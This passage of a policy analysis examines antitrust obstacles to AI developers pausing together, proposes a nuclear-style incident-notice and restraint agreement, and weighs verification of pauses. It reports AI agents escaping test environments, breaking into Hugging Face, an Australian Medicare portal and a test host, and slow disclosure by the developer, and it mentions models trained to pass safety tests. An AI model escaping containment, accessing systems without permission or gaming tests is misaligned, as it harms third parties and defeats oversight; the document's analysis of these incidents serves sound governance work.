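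The comparison is weaker on motive, because Bush and Gorbachev were giving up weapons they no longer wanted, whereas AI developers badly want the next model. A company that secretly kept training while its rivals waited could win customers and keep them, so the developers' situation is closer to the second payoff table, where a party gains by cheating. So far, developers have matched each other in giving evaluators access, which puts them at little disadvantage in the race, but not in slowing down.

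Competing companies also face a legal risk that two presidents do not. If companies publicly invite each other to show restraint, the exchange can be used as evidence against them in court.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, are illegal *per se*, which means courts condemn them without hearing any justification.

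Felstead, who studies antitrust and AI at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues that a coordinated pause could count as a limit on output, because the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. The law protects competition in developing products as well as in selling them. In 1969, for example, the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the carmakers settled.

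The developers would answer that they were slowing down for public safety. Courts have been unreceptive to such arguments. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for buyers, so an industry could not exempt itself by arguing that competition was harmful in its case.

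Felstead accepts that a court might treat advanced AI differently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies. But a company's lawyers have to consider that finding out could take years of litigation, and that private plaintiffs can claim treble damages, three times what they lost.

The legal risk depends on how closely the companies coordinate. If each decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. A formal contract to pause together carries the most risk. The risk falls in between if each company signs separately with the same outside auditor, who tests the models and decides when a pause is due. Felstead finds this arrangement easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back the others' products.

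A pause would be more likely to hold if it had a clear trigger, a duty to notify, a way to check compliance and consequences for cheating. The same terms help agreements between states hold. But they would also give a plaintiff a written record of what the competitors had agreed. A vague understanding is safer in court but may achieve little, as the 1973 agreement between Nixon and Brezhnev shows.

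OpenAI's old promise to help a rival has the same difficulty. A company may announce such a promise on its own, but to carry it out, it would need an agreement with the rival to stop competing, which the government or a customer could challenge.

### The suit of 18 September

Six days after Amodei's first essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes their complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*. The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. They are suing on behalf of a wider class of customers and want treble damages, a court order against the alleged agreement and a jury trial.

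The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the alleged offer and his rivals' replies as the alleged acceptance. It does not allege that the companies' safety worries are fake.

The plaintiffs also cite the companies' remarks about the law to argue that the companies knew they might be breaking it and went ahead. Amodei had written that government mediation would help and that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

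In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent the same letter to eight film distributors and listed all eight as addressees. The distributors did what he asked, and the Supreme Court found an unlawful agreement without proof that they had discussed it with one another. A Sherman Act conspiracy therefore does not require a contract, so the developers could still be found to have conspired even though they signed no agreement on pace.

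The companies also have good arguments. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court held that a complaint must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Each developer had its own reasons to be more careful after the summer's incidents. Altman matched Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, but that promise does not limit output. The plaintiffs must also show that they were harmed as customers, which is hard when the companies kept releasing new models. Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work is probably more awkward for the defence than the public essays, because it raises the question of what the companies discussed in private.

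When the press reported the suit on 20 and 21 September, only the complaint had been filed. Defendants in such cases normally ask the judge to dismiss the complaint before either side has to hand over documents. If the judge refused, the plaintiffs could demand the companies' internal messages about the talks. That prospect may make the companies more cautious with each other, whether or not the plaintiffs have a good case.

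### Guidance, a waiver or a law

The mildest remedy is government guidance. In December 2024 the US antitrust agencies withdrew guidelines that had told competitors which kinds of cooperation were safe. The agencies opened an inquiry into a replacement early in 2026 and closed the comment period in May, but they had issued nothing by July, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Felstead wants new guidelines to explain when a court should judge a pausing arrangement by the rule of reason. However, guidance only describes what the federal agencies intend to do. It would not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing, so a suit like *Buist* could still go ahead.

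A waiver would protect companies more directly. According to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026), Amodei requested one that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that Lehane has said the three companies need no waiver to work together on safety. Both men could be right, because companies run a much smaller antitrust risk when they compare methods for testing a model than when they discuss when to train the next one.

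Approval by federal officials does not give companies immunity from antitrust law unless Congress has authorised it. The Supreme Court ruled this in 1940, after American oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol in the 1930s to support its price argued that officials had known and approved. Trump's signature on the accord therefore does not protect the regular meetings on standards that it calls for, although common safety standards are usually easier to defend than limits on output.

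Existing laws offer some protection against antitrust claims. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act lets companies register a joint research venture, which guarantees that courts will judge it under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss. Holland & Knight considers this protection only partial, and the Act was written for companies that want to collaborate on research rather than limit it. The Defense Production Act goes further. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Using it for a slowdown would require the president's support, and Trump rejected Amodei's proposal.

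Some members of Congress also oppose a new antitrust waiver. Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have asked whether it would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

Felstead thinks a statute would be the cleanest solution. If it required every frontier developer to stop at a stated level of capability, a company that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its competitors. In June he saw no sign that such a law was imminent.

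In his November essay, Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and a waiting period before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He also wants regulators to be able to block training or release when safety has not kept up with capability. Companies may jointly lobby for such a law even if it would hurt their competitors, because American courts treat petitioning the government as protected. But until a law passes, each company can act with legal safety only on its own, and Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one company would mostly change who is ahead.

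### The charge of regulatory capture

In August, David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. In September he told the developers to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". If they insisted on a framework of their own, he wrote, it would be "just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them against competitors or the public. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes his post and adds that audits are a fixed cost, which a large company absorbs easily but a start-up may not.

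Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) explains how Anthropic could turn its own restraint into an advantage over rivals. A company first accepts a burden it can manage, such as embedded evaluators, and then asks the state to impose the same burden on rivals who find it harder to bear. The company gains the advantage only once the law binds those rivals too.

Amodei anticipated the accusation. He wrote in September that Anthropic had supported regulation even when this got it accused of capture, and that it had tried to put "prudence over profit". In November he added that it had several times given up revenue or much of its lead. These are the company's own claims about itself, but his proposals also bear on the charge. The rules would apply to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. States could pass stricter laws in many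 areas. Townhall had complained that the first essay ignored liability for harm. The second essay proposed that companies remain liable for careless damage even if they had followed the safety rules.

The concern about companies that are catching up remains. According to Townhall, Meta's openly published models trail the best closed ones by about four months, which probably puts Meta near enough to the frontier for the rules to apply. A 90-day wait would also bind the leader, and might help a follower that had not yet reached the threshold. Audits and security requirements, however, would be harder for a company with less money to meet. A law can both protect the public and favour established companies, so proof of a selfish motive would not show that the safety rules were unnecessary.

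Some safety advocates have the opposite complaint. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary by thezvi, argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence to set an example on safety, and that its safety standard is "still woefully inadequate".

Sacks also accused METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and that Amodei named as a suitable evaluator, of being "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but that part of its funding comes from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

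An evaluator with such ties is not necessarily biased. METR has published an estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which was inconvenient for a company calling for a slower pace. But a rival deciding whether to hold back must also trust the evaluator, and it has no say in whom Anthropic hires. The accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor by the end of December, while Amodei's proposed law would give testing to government agencies or organisations they license.

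## What a consultation and restraint agreement between AI developers would contain

Two developers that wanted more than separate public promises could adapt the main terms of the nuclear agreements into a short contract. They would agree to warn each other about incidents, talk immediately when either was worried, and hold back for a limited time during those talks. Neither would have a right to inspect the other.

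### A model agreement

The six clauses below are an illustration. No company has proposed them, and the time limits are only examples.

| Clause | What each developer promises | Nearest nuclear precedent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice | To tell the other within 24 hours of learning that one of its AI systems has escaped from a test environment or entered someone else's computers without permission, and to stop that system at once | The 1971 agreement on accidents, with a deadline like that of the 1988 launch notices |
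| 2. Consultation | To send technical staff to urgent talks within 24 hours if the other asks for them after an incident | Article IV of the 1973 agreement |
| 3. Restraint | To start no new large training run while talks about a break-in continue, for up to six weeks | The test moratorium of 1958–61 |
| 4. Meetings | To review all incidents with the other's engineers every three months, and to exchange a test message every day | The yearly Incidents at Sea reviews and the two-hourly tests between the risk reduction centres |
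| 5. Governments | To send each notice at the same time to its own government and to the owner of any affected system | Article V of the 1973 agreement, which allowed this but did not require it |
| 6. Exit | To give four months' notice and reasons before leaving, and to complete any pause already under way | Withdrawal clauses in arms control treaties |

The parties would have to define a large training run, most simply by setting a minimum number of computing operations. The restraint clause would also create most of the antitrust risk.

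### Notice of incidents

The model clause requires a developer to report any escape, even one that did no harm. Like the 1988 launch agreement, it specifies the event to be reported, whereas the 1971 agreement left the sender to judge the danger. Two incidents in 2026, both involving OpenAI's agents, show what such a clause might have changed.

| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
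| Early warning inside OpenAI | Late May and June | None reported |
| Break-in | Weekend of 11 July | 18 June |
| Who detected it | Hugging Face, within days | OpenAI, by 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | About ten days after the break-in | 10 September |
| The public learned of it | 16 July, and of OpenAI's role on 21 July | 24 September |

In late May, an OpenAI team saw that models under test were reaching the open internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. An alert in June did not stop the evaluation. After the attack in July, Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and announced it without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI notified Hugging Face after a ten-day delay, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI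 took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had found the unusual activity, but did not say when. If staff linked the activity to the attack only a day or two before the statement, a deadline running from that moment would have saved almost no time. The duty to report an escape would have given the other developer notice about six weeks before the attack, because OpenAI's models were already escaping in late May.

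That warning could have helped other companies. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also broken into real systems during testing. It also reports that OpenAI's agents found a weakness in a machine that their own test environment ran on. This happened on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the attack, so the duty to stop the system at once, modelled on Article 2 of the 1971 agreement, would have mattered too.

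In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files behind a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance programme Medicare. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI emailed the agency 84 days after the first access. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents the government released in November, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. OpenAI was therefore unaware of the incident for up to 55 of the 84 days, and for at least 29 it knew but had not told the agency.

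A 24-hour deadline would have removed nearly all of the 29 days but none of the 55. OpenAI found the incident in a review of past activity that it began after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The notice clause therefore needs a second deadline, for finding incidents. For example, it could require each developer to check its agents' records for break-ins within a week of every test. The launch agreements needed no such rule, because a government usually knows at once that it has launched a missile.

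A notice should count as delivered only when a named duty officer has confirmed receiving it. OpenAI's email went to a mailbox where the public can report security flaws. Staff opened it about 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials. Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, admitted that staff checked the mailbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. Norway's notice of its 1995 research rocket launch also failed to reach the people who needed it.

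A developer may also have good reasons to stay silent. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that Australia's inquiry was to examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. A notice can also reveal an unrepaired flaw. OpenAI's reporting framework of 16 September puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track", partly for security reasons. The framework's first six reports apparently did not include the Medicare case.

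The other developer also cannot count on noticing that a notice is missing. Hugging Face detected its intruder but could not identify it. Australia's systems detected nothing, and the government wanted to know why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The notice clause has a precise trigger and a deadline, but the temptation to withhold a notice is stronger than with launch notices, and a missing one is harder to detect. The parties could reduce the temptation by agreeing that a first notice admits no fault and may leave out technical details until the owner has fixed the flaw, although they could not protect each other from prosecution.

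### Urgent consultation

After the Hugging Face attack, executives at other AI companies had to ask for details in public. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July, and that on 24 July the company promised a technical report but gave no publication date. OpenAI published the report on 26 August, alongside reports from two outside research organisations (all three are covered in Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Rivals running similar tests waited 36 days for the report after OpenAI first acknowledged its role.

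OpenAI notified the Australian government by email and offered a briefing in the same message. Officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until they held a technical briefing with the company twelve days later, on 22 September. The recipient of a notice learns that something happened, but often needs to question the engineers to understand it.

The model clause fixes two faults in Article IV of the 1973 agreement. One developer's request is enough to require a consultation, so the two do not have to agree that a danger "appears" to exist. The clause also sets a deadline, which makes a refusal easy to see. A developer gains little by refusing to attend, and it can use the same clause when its rival has an incident.

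A developer could still attend the talks and reveal nothing. Washington and Moscow were in constant contact in October 1973, yet each withheld what the other most needed to know. The contract could therefore list questions that the developer must answer in the first meeting: which system was involved, what it did, whether it has stopped, and what others should check. Limiting the talks to an incident that has already happened would also discourage developers from calling them to learn each other's secrets.

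### What a six-week pause would cost

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single capabilities index. The best score on the index has been rising by roughly 15 points a year. At that rate, six weeks of progress is about 1.7 points (15 × 6/52). Models that have taken the lead have held it for a median of about seven weeks, so a leading developer that pauses for six weeks may give up most of its time in the lead.

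The gap between the United States and China is larger, about seven months according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). The table compares pauses of different lengths with both figures.

| Length of pause | Index points | Share of a seven-week lead | Share of a seven-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.6 | 29% | 7% |
| 6 weeks | 1.7 | 86% | 20% |
| 3 months | 3.8 | 186% | 43% |
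| 6 months | 7.5 | 371% | 86% |

If both developers pause, neither falls behind the other, though a third company may overtake them. If one secretly continues, the other falls up to 1.7 points behind. That is a serious commercial loss, but at the recent pace the honest developer could make up those points in six weeks.

These figures probably overstate the cost, because the clause stops only the start of large training runs. Engineers could keep improving their methods on smaller models and use the results afterwards, which also reduces the benefit of the pause. Alaga and Schuett warned in *Coordinated pausing* (2023) that improvements saved up during a pause could produce a sudden jump in ability when it ended. They also noted that some safety techniques make models more capable, so even a developer that spent the six weeks on safety might end up with a stronger model.

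A developer might also try to use the clause against its rival. Alaga and Schuett describe how a leading company could dishonestly trigger a pause to protect its position, and a company that is behind might trigger one to catch up. The model clause limits this by requiring an actual break-in at a third party before a pause, which is embarrassing and possibly criminal. But a developer that knows a notice will stop its next training run has one more reason to hide the incident. An escape without a break-in therefore requires only notice and, if the other developer asks, talks.

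The two companies could start smaller. In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, McNamara (2024) suggests that great powers revive a Cold War idea called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction, or GRIT. One side takes a small conciliatory step, invites the other to match it, and goes further only if the other does. For developers, a first pause of two weeks would put only about 0.6 points at risk. If both companies kept to it, a longer pause could follow, but each would first need some way to know that the other had paused.

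### How long a secret training run could stay hidden

A developer could break the restraint clause without building anything, by assigning some of the chips already in its data centres to a new model. Outsiders could look for evidence in four places.

- *Power use.* A large data centre draws a lot of electricity whether it is training a model or answering customers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be difficult to tell from power use alone what the chips are doing, especially if the operator wants to hide it.
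- *Suppliers.* Chip makers and builders would notice a new site, but Finke reports that even the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took around four months. A cheater would hardly build one for a six-week pause. A cloud company that rents out chips knows how many a customer is using, though it may owe that customer confidentiality.
- *Staff.* Many engineers would have to know about a large run, and some might object or move to a competitor. A colleague's warning is probably the likeliest way for a rival to find out early.
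- *Leaks and releases.* A new model would eventually appear on the market. Its developer could claim to have started training before the pause, and outsiders would struggle to disprove it.

A training run that began on the first day of the pause could therefore plausibly stay secret until the pause ended, and perhaps for several months afterward. Starting a run produces no signal comparable to that of a nuclear explosion, and is closer to the hidden preparations for the Soviet tests of 1961.

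The agreement can survive a long lag. With the payoffs used earlier for a secret weapon, a developer must value next month at least 89 per cent as much as this one for the agreement to survive a six-month lag. An established company might well value it that much. But this result holds only if the cheater keeps no lasting advantage and the injured company can identify the breach. On present evidence, the restraint clause is the weakest of the six.

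### Meetings, governments and exit

The clause on quarterly meetings is the easiest to keep. The American and Soviet naval reviews showed that a shared practical subject can keep rivals meeting when relations are bad. AI developers have such a subject, because at least three of them have had models break into real systems. Their engineers would learn how another company's agents escaped, so they would have a reason to attend even when the chief executives are quarrelling. The other companies would notice a missed meeting or test message the same day.

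Officers at sea could compare two crews' accounts of the same encounter, but a developer usually has only its rival's account of what happened inside the rival's laboratory. At the meetings, the parties could still identify late notices by comparing the dates when each incident happened, when staff found it, and when notice was given. A party could legitimately complain about a pattern of long gaps.

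The government clause covers people who do not attend those meetings. OpenAI reported on 28 July that, as part of the Hugging Face incident, its models had also got into four accounts on other online services, and that it would keep notifying the owners of affected services directly. Existing law may not always require a report. The Next Web notes that Europe's reporting rules may not apply to the model that did most of the work in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI described the unreleased model involved as an internal research prototype, and a contract can explicitly cover such models.

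Telling a government is riskier for a developer than telling a competitor, because a government can prosecute the developer. The notice clause encourages developers to tell the government anyway, because once a rival has a copy of the notice, a developer that did not tell the authorities would run a high risk of exposure. Prompt notice would also give Washington information to pass to Beijing through their incident channel if the affected system were in China.

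For the exit clause, Finke surveyed the withdrawal terms of earlier treaties. Several let a country leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. START I required six months' notice, while New START and the Biological Weapons Convention required three. Finke recommends four months' notice for an international limit on AI training, so that members have time to react if an outsider starts building a large data centre. In an earlier study of 86 international agreements, just over a quarter had shorter notice periods.

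Four months' notice also stops a developer from leaving just to escape a six-week pause. Similarly, a state can't complete its withdrawal from the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons while it is fighting a war. Under the model clause, a departing developer gives its reasons, but the other party can't rule on them. This avoids disputes like the one over whether North Korea validly left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

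The notice period has the same gap as the test moratorium, because a developer could spend the four months preparing its next run and start it as soon as they end. It could also break the contract. Alaga and Schuett point out that courts in many countries rarely force a company to keep such a promise, so a developer might continue training and pay the penalty.

### Coordinated pausing in four versions

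Alaga and Schuett designed a more ambitious scheme, in which the trigger is a dangerous ability that testers find before anyone is harmed. It has five steps:

1. Testers check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models.
3. The other developers receive notice and pause related work too.
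4. The developer and outside experts investigate the model and add safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the model meets a safety standard, which may be stricter than the test it failed.

During the pause, developers would also hold back related research papers and restrict access to similar models they had already released. The four versions differ mainly in who runs the scheme.

| Version | Who tests | Who tells the other developers | Who checks the pause | Who decides when it ends |
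|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Developers publish results | The public and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The developer whose model failed | The other developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

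The model agreement is closest to the second version, with a narrower trigger and no auditor. Alaga and Schuett prefer any of the other three versions to voluntary pausing, which they accept only as a temporary measure. They want a legal duty eventually, but think the mutual auditor is near the best balance between usefulness and what developers might accept.

Alaga and Schuett's trigger is a failed test, which can come before any break-in but is much easier to dispute. They do not set the level at which a model fails, and they expect developers to be tempted to train models to pass the tests. The version a company releases may also differ from the one the auditor examined. It is simpler to establish whether an agent entered a stranger's computers, but the harm may have happened before anyone checks.

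A mutual auditor would avoid some of the difficulty of two rivals policing each other. In an expert survey of 51 respondents that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93 per cent agreed that developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Having one laboratory scrutinise another was among the least popular proposals, though more respondents supported it than opposed it. A single auditor would apply the same tests to everyone, but every developer would have to trust it with decisions worth billions of dollars.

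### The case that restraint on training needs verification

Many specialists would reject an uninspected pause. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that rivals may refuse to limit their most advanced AI unless they can confirm that others are doing the same, since holding back alone could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. They say inspectors must confirm both that a party's declared computing work is what the party says it is and that the party is doing no undeclared work elsewhere.

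They propose six largely independent ways to do this:

- Security features inside AI chips could keep a record of what the chips have done.
- Devices attached to the cables between chips could check the data passing through them.
- Sensors such as power meters could show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing.
- Whistleblower programmes could give employees a safe way to report a breach.
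- Inspectors could interview staff.
- Intelligence agencies could look for hidden activity.

The methods that rely on people need the least preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work if staff were loyal and kept the secret. The chip records, cable devices and sensors could provide stronger evidence, but Baker and colleagues think a determined cheat could probably get around them until research advances substantially. Scher and Thiergart conclude that most of the methods they examined need years of development. They are more hopeful about sending inspectors into data centres, which could begin sooner if governments allowed it.

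Hidden computing is a particular worry because developers can spread one training run over many smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the few factories that make them, rather than search for secret data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty on this basis. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, monitor those above 10²², and require any group of more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored facility.

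Scher and colleagues also want every country to take part. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They believe superintelligence built with current methods could cause human extinction, and on that view an agreement between two companies would leave most of the danger in place.

Their argument is strong for a halt that lasts years, because the temptation to cheat grows with the length of the halt and the stakes. It is less decisive for a six-week pause after an incident. The two developers need that time to find out what happened and protect their own systems, and each can do some of this even if the other is training. But a developer that suspects cheating may resume early, and its rival would have no way to reassure it.

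Embedded evaluators could verify a pause, but not on the terms that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced, which let each company choose its own evaluator. The agreement would be verified if both developers accepted the same evaluator or each other's, gave the evaluators access to training schedules and computing records, and let them tell the other developer whether the pause was holding.

The evaluator could report only "yes" or "no", which would protect secrets much as the INF Treaty's missile sensor did. It could also check incident records for missing notices. The consultation clause and the meetings would not need an evaluator, because the other party can see who attends.

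An evaluator with access inside one company can examine the computers it knows about, but the developer might rent others through a partner. Checking invoices and interviewing staff would make this harder to hide. These checks may be enough for a short pause between two companies that already have outside staff on site, but they would be far too weak for a treaty between governments that could order thousands of people to keep a secret.

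### How far the nuclear comparison fits

Scholars disagree about whether AI policymakers can learn much from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from that history. Critics object that AI is general-purpose software that changes quickly and is hard to detect. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear weapons from early on. There is also far less agreement about AI's dangers than there was about the dangers of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. McNamara reports another objection, that old analogies distract policymakers from designing rules for what is new about AI.

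Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two cases differ. It can supply concepts, show what is unlikely to work, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Its usefulness depends largely on what one borrows. Deadlines, duty officers and regular meetings help people exchange warnings about AI agents as well as missiles. The technology matters far more for a promise of restraint, because the promise's success depends on what each party can see and what a cheater can gain.

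Most of the nuclear agreements in this history had two parties, but six companies signed the White House accord. Six developers would need 15 separate agreements, one for each pair, so a shared office or auditor would make more sense. A joint pause is also more fragile in a larger group. If each developer had an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping it, the chance that all would keep it would be 81 per cent with two developers and 53 per cent with six. France showed during the test moratorium how a country outside the agreement can unsettle those inside it.

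Commercial secrecy makes notices more sensitive than they were between navies. A report on an escaped agent may reveal what a company is training and how it tests its models, which a competitor could use. However, the two companies may buy chips from the same supplier, rent from the same cloud firms and hire each other's former employees. These ties would make a large deception harder to keep up than it was between Washington and Moscow.

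Open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them, have no close nuclear equivalent. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw it or stop others from modifying it. Alaga and Schuett therefore want participants to keep their frontier models on their own servers. A company whose business depends on publishing its models might accept the notice clause and the meetings but refuse that condition.

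Developers abroad limit how long any pause can last. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett gave three reasons why Chinese companies were unlikely to catch up during a pause: pauses would be short, American export controls restricted the supply of chips, and fear of the Communist Party discouraged Chinese companies from building frontier language models. The last reason is less convincing now that Finke puts the gap at seven months. The first still holds for a six-week pause, which would take up about a fifth of that gap. Repeated pauses would soon use up the rest.

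The most serious difference is that a cheater might gain a lasting advantage. The United States could respond to the Soviet tests of 1961 with its own, but a developer whose new model helps to build the next one might pull further ahead each month. The median lead of about seven weeks suggests that this has not usually happened so far, but people did most of the research during most of that period. If leads grew, so would the incentive to cheat during a pause, and the two developers would need a shared evaluator before they agreed to another pause.
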